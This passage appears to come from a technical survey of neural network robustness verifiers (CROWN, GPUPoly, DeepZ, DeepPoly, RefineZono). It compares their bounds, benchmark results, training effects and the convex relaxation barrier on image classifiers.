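The input region matters more. An ℓp ball limits the size of the change to the whole image, with p setting how the size is measured: for p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the limiting case. After the last substitution, the bound is a linear function of the pixels, and its largest value on a ball with centre x0 and radius ε has a simple formula,

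Λ·x0 + ε·‖Λ‖q + constant, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For an L∞ ball, q is 1 and the middle term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. The bound x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 for x11 therefore has a maximum of 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 on the square. On the disc of radius 1 inside the square, q is 2 and the maximum is √1.25 + 4, about 5.12. DeepPoly as published in 2019 would have to enclose the disc in the square first. The formula also works with DeepPoly because only the last step changes, and Le and colleagues use it this way in their 2026 account.

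With quadratic bounds, CROWN can follow the bend of a ReLU more closely, but the substituted expression is then quadratic too. Finding its extreme values is hard in general, so Zhang and colleagues choose curves that keep the problem convex. They tested this version only on two-layer networks.

DeepPoly's experiments measure verified robustness at a fixed ε, whereas CROWN searches for the largest ε at which it can verify each image. It tries a value, then raises it after a success or lowers it after a failure. All the neuron ranges change with ε, so each trial repeats the whole analysis.

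CROWN is more precise than Fast-Lin but slower, because it needs two backward passes to compute the upper and lower bounds. Fast-Lin's parallel lines let it compute both in one pass. Zhang and colleagues say that CROWN takes less than twice as long, but their measurements on the two largest networks they compared range from 1.7 to 2.3 times Fast-Lin's time, about what one would expect from two passes.

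### GPUPoly

Back-substitution suits graphics processors (GPUs) because a verifier can process a whole layer at once. Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly to exploit this. It computes the same bounds as DeepPoly in a different way. *ERAN*, the ETH Zurich group's collection of verifiers, includes GPUPoly alongside DeepZ and DeepPoly.

GPUPoly stores the expressions for all neurons of a layer as one matrix, with a row for each neuron to be bounded and a column for each neuron that appears in the expressions. Substituting back through an affine layer is then a single matrix multiplication, which GPUs perform very quickly.

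In convolutional networks, most entries of the full matrix are 0, because a neuron depends only on a small patch of each earlier layer, which Müller and colleagues call its dependence set. For two layers of 30,000 neurons each, the full matrix has 900 million entries. If each entry is an interval of two 64-bit numbers, to cover rounding errors, the matrix takes up 14.4 gigabytes, and the GPU in the experiments had 16. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside the patch, packed into a small dense matrix. If the patch has width W at one layer, its width one layer further back is (W − 1)·s + f, where f is the width of the filter and s is its stride, the number of pixels it moves at a time. With a 3×3 filter and then a 2×2 filter, both with stride 1, the width grows from 1 to 3 to 4. A GPU version of full CROWN built on standard libraries ran out of memory on most of the networks in the same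 tests.

Residual networks, in which a layer can feed two branches that rejoin later, need one more step. GPUPoly substitutes back through each branch separately and adds the two sets of coefficients at the layer where the branches split. Adding them before substituting further lets terms cancel, which can make the bounds tighter. In the running example, x11 − x10 contains variables from two layers. Replacing both at once would use x10's upper bound before the x10 terms cancel, giving a lower bound of −1. Replacing x11 first gives x9 + 1, which has a lower bound of 1.

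The other major change is to skip work that can't affect the result. A stable ReLU's rule is exact and does not depend on how tight its input range is, so a verifier only has to show that the range excludes 0. GPUPoly first runs a fast interval analysis over the network. At each ReLU layer, it removes the rows of neurons that the intervals already show to be stable and back-substitutes only for the rest. During these passes, it regularly re-evaluates the ranges and drops the rows of any more neurons that prove stable. Afterwards, it uses the new ranges to tighten the intervals of later layers. Müller and colleagues state that the final result is the same as DeepPoly's.

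The comparison of the two verifiers used the first 500 test images, with DeepPoly running in parallel on a 14-core processor. Both verifiers proved the same number of properties in every case. DiffAI in the table is a method from the ETH group that computes abstract shapes during training so that the finished network is easy to verify.

| Network | Training | Neurons | DeepPoly, median | GPUPoly, median | Ratio |
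|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | normal | 3,010 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | normal | 88,000 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | normal | 3,010 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 48,000 | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 62,000 | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 230,000 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

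The paper's text gives much smaller speed-ups for the normally trained networks, between 190 and 250 times, which do not match its own measurements. Either way, the speed-ups combine the effects of a better algorithm and much more powerful hardware, and the experiment does not separate the two. Comparing the training methods is more informative because the hardware is the same. GPUPoly took 17 times longer on the MNIST network with 3,010 neurons than on the DiffAI network with 48,000.

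Skipping helps little on networks trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), which finds adversarial examples by taking repeated small steps along the network's gradient and moving back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Training on these examples makes a network harder to attack but does not optimize for tight intervals. The interval analysis then gives wide ranges, most ReLUs look unstable, and GPUPoly has to substitute back for nearly all of them. On an 18-layer residual network with 558,000 neurons, GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image after PGD training and 16.9 milliseconds after DiffAI training, even though ε was nearly 16 times as large for the DiffAI network.

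Serre, Müller and colleagues report in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, a poster on the same work, that GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly on networks trained with PGD. The comparison is presumably with DeepPoly's full back-substitution on the same GPU, since even for normally trained networks, verification was about a thousand times faster than on the CPU.

The networks that are fast to verify are also less accurate. Of the 1,000 test images, the PGD version of the 18-layer network classified 823 correctly and the DiffAI version only 372. GPUPoly's best-known result, a median of 34.5 milliseconds for a residual network with almost a million neurons, also comes from a DiffAI network, which classified 356 of the images correctly. Verification takes orders of magnitude longer than the median for images where the intervals leave too many neurons that could be either active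 or inactive.

### Fewer passes

Verifiers still skip backward passes this way. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that starts with interval analysis and runs CROWN's backward passes only for unstable neurons. The tool also offers CROWN-IBP as a faster, less precise setting.

Branch and bound, which splits a problem after a failed proof as Charon does, needs new passes for every subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reuses the linear constraints these passes already produce to shrink the region that remains to be checked. In the running example with bias 0.5, Fast-Lin's lower bound for x11 − x12 is 0.75·x1 + 0.5, which can be as low as −0.25, so the proof fails. But the bound is positive wherever x1 is greater than −2/3, so only the strip with x1 between −1 and −2/3, a sixth of the original square, still has to be checked. The next pass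 can start from that strip with tighter ranges. On benchmarks from the field's annual competition and from earlier papers, *Clip-and-Verify* reports up to 96% fewer subproblems.

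## Measured precision and speed on image classifiers

The papers that introduced DeepZ and DeepPoly contain the first measurements of them, made on CPUs. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 and Fast-Lin in 2018, and compared DeepPoly with all three in 2019. GPUPoly's timings date from 2020.

### How the tests worked

Both sets of tests use the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each property to prove is local robustness on the L∞ ball around one image, for one value of ε. The networks have between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. Tests on the fully connected networks ran on a 10-core desktop processor with 64 gigabytes of memory, and tests on the convolutional networks ran on a 14-core server processor with 512 gigabytes. Each run in the DeepZ tests was limited to 10 minutes.

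The values of ε are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Image files store pixels in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so ε = 0.1 on MNIST allows each pixel to change by up to 25 steps. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, the DeepPoly tests used ε up to 0.0012, less than a third of one step. The original is the only image in a ball that small that a file could store. The proofs still cover every real-valued input in the ball and show which verifier is tighter, but they offer no protection against an attacker who can only change stored pixel values.

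The DeepPoly tests leave out images that the network misclassifies, so verified robustness can look high on an inaccurate network. Singh's slides *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, which came after the DeepPoly paper, give both accuracy and verified robustness for some networks. One convolutional CIFAR-10 network, trained with a defence by Wong and colleagues, classified 38 of the 100 images correctly, and DeepPoly proved 35% of those robust at ε = 0.03, or about 13 of the original 100.

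Neither paper reports how many of the unproved properties an attack could refute, so all of them remain undecided.

### Four verifiers on one small network

The only test that includes all four verifiers uses a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, whose architecture comes from the AI2 paper. Singh and colleagues ran every verifier on a single thread because AI2's ReLU step, unlike that of the other three, cannot run efficiently in parallel. They tested six values of ε between 0.005 and 0.03.

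DeepPoly proved the most properties and was also the fastest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same share because their bounds are mathematically identical, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was clearly slower and less precise than the other three. Since AI2 and DeepZ both use zonotopes, the difference between them comes from the ReLU step. Replacing AI2's generic split and merge in that step made the analysis both faster and more precise.

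In the DeepZ tests, Singh and colleagues also tried a verifier that bounds the network by solving a dual optimization problem, but it timed out on every property.

One network with 610 units is limited evidence for ranking four tools. The remaining tests use larger networks but compare only the parallel versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

### Fully connected networks

On every fully connected network, DeepPoly proved more properties than DeepZ and was faster. The table gives the results that Singh and colleagues quote as examples.

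| Network | Hidden units | Layers | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepPoly's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1,810 | 9 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | up to 4 times |
| MNIST, ReLU | 4,106 | 4 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | up to 2.5 times |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 6 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | more than 2 times |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 6 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | more than 2 times |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 610 | 6 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | up to 7 times |
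| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,810 | 9 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | up to 5 times |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7,178 | 7 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | up to 4.5 times |

On the ReLU networks, the gap is between 20 and 23 percentage points. These values of ε probably show DeepPoly at its best, because the gap closes when ε is small enough that both verifiers prove nearly everything or large enough that neither proves anything.

Verified robustness falls quickly as ε grows, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its ε. DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties on the 1,810-unit MNIST network at ε = 0.01. Singh's slides report 29% at ε = 0.015 for a network with the same architecture.

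The number of hidden units is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Both verifiers proved more on the CIFAR-10 network with 7,178 units than on the one with 610. Among the ReLU networks, the 9-layer ones had the lowest results on each dataset. This fits with errors building up from layer to layer, but the networks come from different earlier papers and differ in more than depth.

Part of DeepPoly's advantage builds up across layers, because tighter ranges in one layer leave fewer unstable neurons in the next, which tightens the ranges after it. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in the two smaller MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every ε they tested.

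The largest gaps in precision between DeepPoly and DeepZ appear with sigmoid and tanh. For these functions, DeepPoly's shape is smaller than DeepZ's only at neurons whose range lies entirely on one side of 0, so the whole advantage must start there. In a six-layer network, that advantage raised precision from 1% with DeepZ to 94% with DeepPoly.

DeepZ did better in the 2018 tests, where it proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 on a sigmoid network with 3,010 units. In the 2019 tests, it proved 23% at the same ε on a sigmoid network of the same size. Both networks had adversarial training. The 2018 training used attacks with ε = 0.3, but the 2019 paper does not give the value it used, so a difference in training is the likely cause of the gap.

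### Large convolutional networks

The main results in both papers come from convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the ETH group's method for making networks easy to verify. The table combines measurements from both papers. Times are averages per property.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ, time | DeepPoly, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
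| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | not tested | 29 s | not tested |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

Skip is a network with two convolutional branches that join before the last layers. On ConvSuper, the largest network, both papers report results only for ε = 0.1.

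Unlike on the fully connected networks, DeepPoly's largest gain over DeepZ on the convolutional networks is only 7 percentage points, and DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long because zonotopes make better use of the sparse weights of convolutional layers. At ε = 0.2 on MNIST ConvBig, DeepZ proved slightly more, but the difference is probably a single image, since each figure is based on at most 100 images.

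The same pattern is clearer on a smaller network, ConvSmall, which has 3,604 hidden units and was also trained with DiffAI on MNIST. DeepZ proved slightly more properties than DeepPoly for every ε up to 0.1, but at ε = 0.12 DeepZ proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. The order also reversed on the CIFAR-10 version, where DeepZ was slightly ahead at ε = 0.008 and DeepPoly was ahead at 0.012.

Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than the competing tools on their benchmarks. Their results support this for fully connected networks, but not for convolutional ones. On a convolutional network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ was the better choice at small and moderate ε because it proved about as much in much less time.

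### Training a network for the verifier

A result like 97% on 88,500 units depends on how the network was trained as well as on the verifier.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its output is for an image. Adversarial training does the same with an attacked version of the image. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) instead passes a whole region of inputs through the network as an abstract shape and computes the loss from the output shape. Gradient descent works here because the abstract transformers consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, which, like the network itself, have gradients almost everywhere.

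The usual loss for a classifier with scores x1, x2, … and correct label t is

log(1 + Σ exp(xj − xt)),

where the sum covers all the wrong labels j. If the verifier knows an upper bound dj on xj − xt over the region, then no input in the region can have a loss above

log(1 + Σ exp(dj)).

Training that reduces this second quantity pushes every dj down, and the robustness proof succeeds once they are all negative. The training objective is thus a smooth version of the condition the verifier later checks.

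The bound can fall because the network becomes more robust, or because it becomes easier to analyse while staying equally robust. The running example shows the second case. The Box domain's lower bound on x11 − x12 is b − 2, where b is the bias of x11. The property holds for every positive b, but with the original bias of 1 the lower bound is −1 and the proof fails. Training against the Box bound would raise b, and once b exceeded 2, Box would prove the property, although the network was already robust on this region.

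In a real classifier, a larger bias in favour of one label would also push other images towards that label. Changes that make a network easier to verify can therefore make it less accurate, which is consistent with the low accuracy of the DiffAI networks in GPUPoly's tests.

Mirman, Singh and Vechev later extended DiffAI to much larger architectures, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019). They added layers that adjust the abstraction's precision inside the network, so that training can balance tight bounds against computation.

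### Separating the training from the verifier

Both papers test one architecture, ConvSmall, after three kinds of training to see how much the training contributes to the results. ConvSmall has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The undefended version was trained only on ordinary images. The second was trained on attacks from a variant of PGD that took 22 gradient steps per attack, and the third was trained with DiffAI.

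DeepZ and DeepPoly proved the most properties on the DiffAI version of the network for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they also proved more on the PGD version than on the undefended one. DeepZ proved 95% of properties on the MNIST DiffAI network at ε = 0.1 and 75% on the CIFAR-10 one at ε = 0.01. Its average time stayed within 2 seconds on the MNIST network and 3 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network. DeepPoly ran up to twice as fast on the MNIST DiffAI network as on the other two versions.

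PGD training did not consistently make fully connected networks easier to verify. On an MNIST network with 3,010 units trained against attacks with ε = 0.3, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04, the largest value tested. It proved 58% at ε = 0.01 on the undefended 4,106-unit network, but the two networks also differ in size and depth. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues found that fully connected ReLU networks with PGD training were not significantly easier to verify than undefended ones.

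Two entries in Singh's later slides suggest that even retraining with the same method can matter more than the choice of verifier. They list MNIST networks with the same names, sizes, training method and values of ε as in the DeepPoly paper.

| DiffAI network | ε | DeepPoly, 2019 paper | DeepPoly, later slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 70% | 13% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 43% in 88 s | 93% in 12.3 s |

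The slides do not explain the changes. An improved verifier could account for the rise from 43% to 93%, but not for the fall from 70% to 13%. The group had probably trained new networks. If so, retraining changed the same verifier's result by 50 points or more, whereas switching from DeepZ to DeepPoly on a fixed ReLU network changed it by at most 23 points in the figures above.

The training may also explain why DeepZ keeps up with DeepPoly on these networks. Singh and colleagues offer no explanation, but they describe DiffAI as training with abstract transformers for zonotopes, so it may favour networks that zonotopes bound well. Neither verifier's ReLU relaxation contains the other's, so neither has to be more precise on every network. But as ε grows and more neurons become unstable, the smaller area of DeepPoly's relaxations seems to matter more, and DeepPoly overtakes DeepZ.

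The undefended fully connected networks give the cleanest evidence for judging a verifier. They show a large improvement from DeepZ to DeepPoly, but only for small ε and networks of a few thousand units. The results on networks with tens of thousands of units reflect both the verifier and the training.

### Proving robustness to rotation

An L∞ ball contains only small changes to each pixel. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels from black to white, so a ball that contained the rotated image would contain nearly every other image too. DeepPoly can still prove robustness to rotation if another program first encloses the rotated images in boxes.

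The rotation algorithm computes each pixel of the rotated image by finding the point in the original image that moves to that pixel. For a pixel at position (x, y) relative to the centre and an angle θ, one coordinate of that point is x·cos θ + y·sin θ, and the other is similar. The point usually falls between four pixels, so the algorithm takes a weighted average of their values. Because of this interpolation, every angle can produce a slightly different image, so a verifier cannot list them all.

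Singh and colleagues run interval analysis on this algorithm, with an interval of angles as input. For each output pixel, they consider every group of neighbouring pixels that the point could fall between. For each group, they bound the weighted average by interval arithmetic and by the range of the values it combines, since an average cannot lie outside that range. They intersect these two intervals, then join the results from all the groups to get a lower and an upper bound for each pixel of the rotated image. This box is a valid input region for DeepPoly.

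Wide ranges of angles cause two kinds of imprecision. Within one pixel, interval arithmetic treats cos θ and sin θ as independent. For a pixel at (10, 10) and angles from 0 to 90 degrees, both functions range over [0, 1], so the intervals allow x·cos θ + y·sin θ to be anywhere from 0 to 20, although its true range is about 10 to 14.1. Across pixels, a box drops the constraint that all pixels rotate by the same angle, so it also contains images whose left half is rotated by 10 degrees and whose right half is rotated by 50.

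Splitting the range of angles reduces both errors. If DeepPoly proves the property separately for angles from 0 to 1 degree and from 1 to 2, it holds from 0 to 2. But each piece needs its own run of DeepPoly, so very narrow pieces would need too many runs. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the angles into batches and each batch into many tiny parts. They run interval analysis, which is fast, on every part, and the smallest box around all the results in a batch becomes one input region for DeepPoly.

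*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* tests DeepPoly against rotation on one image of a 3 and the 610-unit MNIST network. Every pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. The table shows four attempts to verify that the network still classifies the image correctly.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Interval analysis | DeepPoly | Proved? |
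|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The second attempt bounds every pixel's range rather precisely, but one box over 110 degrees contains too many images that no single rotation produces. The third attempt uses half-degree batches, which are narrow enough for the network analysis, but it fails because the interval analysis of the rotation is still too loose for some of them. The fourth attempt keeps the same batches and runs the interval analysis on 66,000 parts of 1/600 of a degree each. With these tighter boxes, DeepPoly verified all 220 batches in about 1.5 seconds each.

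Singh and colleagues present this as the first proof that a network is robust to rotations, computed with interpolation, of every image in a region. The proof took eight minutes for one image on the smallest network they tested, so it is better evidence that such proofs are possible than that they are practical. The interval analysis does not depend on the network and DeepPoly needed no changes, so the same approach would work for any transformation whose pixel values a program can bound.

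Singh's later slides report rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 units, again with ε = 0.001. The verifier proved 86% of the properties and took 10 seconds. By then, the group was combining sampled angles with Lipschitz optimization, which limits how much a value can change between samples. This gave tighter descriptions of the rotated images than boxes provide.

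### From 88,500 units to today's networks

For the network sizes tested in 2018 and 2019, a verifier was practical if it could check a sample of images in a reasonable time. At 5 seconds per property, DeepZ would need about 14 hours to check all 10,000 MNIST test images on ConvBig at ε = 0.1. DeepPoly, at 50 seconds, would need almost 6 days. On ConvSuper, the same job would take DeepZ about 15 days and DeepPoly 46. These times are for one value of ε on one machine. They might be acceptable for certifying a finished network but would be too slow for checking every version during development. The images were also tiny, with 784 pixel values in MNIST and 3,072 in CIFAR-10.

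VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, now includes networks with millions of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists networks by their number of parameters (weights and biases) instead of hidden units. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two harder image datasets with 100 and 200 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Verifiers get 100 seconds per image on these networks, and teams can choose a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties cover input changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. VGG-16 is included as a challenge, which does not by itself show that verifiers can prove these properties.

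By this measure, image classifiers have grown less than one might expect. The layer sizes in the DeepZ paper imply that ConvSuper already had about 11 million parameters, most of them between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for these benchmarks a year earlier. The two vision transformers in the competition are still much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

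The more important change is which properties count as difficult. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, because those were too easy. CROWN's bounds are nearly the same as DeepPoly's, and the networks were trained with CROWN, so this is another case of training that suits the verifier.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for networks trained with recent methods for provable robustness. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

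| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The first row allows a rough comparison with the 2019 DeepPoly results, because 2/255 is almost exactly 0.008. The verifier proved 79% of the correctly classified images robust (66.0% certified accuracy divided by 83.5% accuracy), while DeepPoly proved 40% on CIFAR-10 ConvBig. Better training, a complete verifier, GPUs and a longer time limit contribute to this difference, but the figures do not show how much each one adds.

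Computation still limits what can be proved. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the wide version of CNN-7 is more accurate than the narrow one but has lower certified accuracy. After 1,000 seconds, 1,433 of the wide network's 10,000 properties were still undecided. If all of those were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrow network.

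## What bounding neurons one at a time loses, and the cost of recovering it

The DeepPoly paper makes its "always more precise" claim only about its benchmarks, and no theorem extends it to other networks. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) write in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* only that DeepPoly "often" gives more precise results than DeepZ. "Always" would be false in general, since there is a counterexample with just two ReLUs.

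### A network on which DeepZ beats DeepPoly

Let x lie in [−1, 1], let a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x + 1), and let the output be a − 0.5·b + 0.5. The second ReLU is stable because its input lies in [0, 2], so b = x + 1. The output is therefore a − 0.5·x, which equals |x|/2 and has a true range of [0, 0.5].

- DeepZ writes a as 0.5·x + 0.25 + 0.25·ε_new. The x terms cancel, which leaves 0.25 + 0.25·ε_new, and the range is [0, 0.5], which is exact.
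- DeepPoly with slope 0 uses a ≥ 0, so the output is at least −0.5·x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1.
- DeepPoly with slope 1 uses a ≥ x, so the output is at least 0.5·x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1.

DeepPoly's area rule has a tie here, but breaking it the other way doesn't help, and DeepPoly can also be less precise than DeepZ when there is no tie. For x in [−1, 3] and the output max(0, x) − 0.75·x, DeepPoly picks slope 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.25, while DeepZ again finds the exact minimum of 0.

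DeepZ can outperform DeepPoly because neither ReLU shape contains the other. Here DeepPoly's shape with slope 0 includes the point x = 1, a = 0, which DeepZ excludes, and DeepZ's band includes x = −1, a = −0.5, which DeepPoly excludes. A smaller area means less excess overall, but a proof depends only on the excess in the direction determined by the later layers.

Which domain gives the tighter bound depends on the weight on x. If the output is a − c·x with c between 0 and 1, the true minimum is 0. DeepZ's lower bound is −|0.5 − c|, and DeepPoly's is −c with slope 0 and −(1 − c) with slope 1. DeepZ's bound is tighter than both DeepPoly bounds when c is between 0.25 and 0.75. DeepPoly's is tighter with slope 0 when c is below 0.25, and with slope 1 when c is above 0.75.

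DeepPoly's domain can represent the bound that DeepZ uses, since a ≥ 0.5·x is a valid linear lower bound, but the 2019 rule never produces it. A verifier that tunes its slopes, as α-CROWN does, can find it.

### The triangle limit

The triangle relaxation lies inside both shapes, so a verifier that kept it at every neuron would be at least as precise as either method, given the same input ranges. In the example above, the triangle keeps both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x. Averaging them gives a ≥ 0.5·x, which makes the lower bound on the output exactly 0.

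The triangle is also imprecise on the running example, where x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 feed two ReLUs, x5 and x6, whose sum x7 never exceeds 2. DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 is 3. The triangle uses the same chord as its upper line, so it also allows 3. It reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where x3 and x4 are both 1 and each chord allows its ReLU to output 1.5.

Any convex shape that contains the ReLU function's points (2, 2) and (−2, 0) must also contain x3 = 1, x5 = 1.5, which is their average with weights ¾ and ¼. The same holds for x4 and x6. But no weighted average of real points of the network gives both at once. If x3 and x4 each equal 2 for three quarters of the weight, then both equal 2 for at least half of it. That is impossible, because x3 + x4 = 2·x1, so they are never both 2. No shape in the plane of one neuron's input and output can express that constraint.

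Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Their framework covers every method that treats the affine steps exactly and encloses each ReLU between a convex lower function and a concave upper one over its input range. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly are all such methods, and the tightest possible one uses the triangle for every ReLU. Methods that solve the dual problem, as Wong and Kolter's does, have the same limit. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem, and so does the Lagrangian dual of the original problem with exact ReLUs.

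Salman et al. then measured how much verification would gain from the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. Their method, LP-ALL, solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its smallest value and one for its largest, using the triangle relaxation at every earlier ReLU. It then solves one more for each wrong label. This is far too slow for ordinary use, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY, Wong and Kolter's method, which computes the same bounds as DeepZ.

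The table gives results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example in the L∞ ball. An exact solver, limited to one hour per problem, gives a range that contains the true value.

| Training | ε | True robust error | Upper bound, LP-ALL | Upper bound, LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
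| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| normal | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, the optimal triangle method improves on DeepZ's bounds by about 10 percentage points, and the exact solver proves at least 27 points more than the triangle method. So for over a quarter of the test images, the exact solver can prove the network robust but no method that relaxes one ReLU at a time can, whatever slopes it picks. The gap nearly disappears when the network has been trained for the same kind of bound.

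A second experiment searched for the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images per dataset. On MNIST, with normal or PGD training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. LP-ALL closed little of this gap. The sample is small, and a stronger attack might have succeeded at smaller radii. But where the exact solver finished in the first experiment, PGD's estimate of the robust error was within 3 points of the true value, so weakness in the attack is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

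Salman and colleagues add that the limit need not hold back training, because a training method can favor networks on which a loose relaxation is accurate. The limit is still an obstacle to verifying a network that someone else has already trained.

Three things loosen the bounds. Each layer's relaxation treats the layer's inputs as a box, the ranges of later layers inherit errors from earlier ones, and every unstable neuron adds some error. The ETH group first worked on reducing the inherited errors.

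### Tightening the ranges: RefineZono

Tightening the range [l, u] of a ReLU's input shrinks DeepZ's band around that ReLU, and if the tighter range no longer contains 0, the error at that neuron disappears. RefineZono, the verifier in Singh and colleagues' *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, tightens these ranges with linear and mixed-integer linear programming, which are slower than DeepZ's own analysis.

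A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe an unstable ReLU y = max(0, x) exactly with one extra variable z that is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

With z = 1, these conditions force y = x, and with z = 0 they force y = 0. If z can be anything between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), which is the chord, so the relaxed program is the triangle relaxation. Solving this linear program (LP) is fast but inexact, while solving the MILP is exact but can take time exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

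RefineZono uses each where it can afford to:

1. It carries a zonotope through the network as DeepZ does. The first affine layer needs no refinement, because the zonotope's ranges there are already exact.
2. After each of the next few affine layers, it selects neurons and solves two MILPs for each, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.
3. In deeper layers, where the MILPs would contain too many ReLUs, it solves LPs instead. In the last layers it may use DeepZ alone.
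4. It passes the tightened ranges to DeepZ's ReLU rule and continues.

The MILP solver has a time limit, often about a second per problem. Stopping it early is sound because it can always return a valid, though looser, bound on the optimum. The verifier selects neurons with a wide range and large outgoing weights first. When Singh and colleagues reversed this order on the 9×200 MNIST network, it verified two fewer images.

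The example network has two inputs in [0, 1] and computes s = x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 − x2), which lies between 0 and 2. The next ReLU takes s − 1 as its input, which DeepZ bounds by [−1.5, 1]. A MILP raises the lower bound to its true value, −1, which cuts the area of the band from 1.5 to 1. LPs then show that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, which proves the property. Without refinement, DeepZ gives bounds of 1.65 and 3.6, and even bounding the difference between the outputs directly gives a lower bound of only −0.45. DeepPoly needs no refinement here, since back-substitution from the difference gives a lower bound of 0.75.

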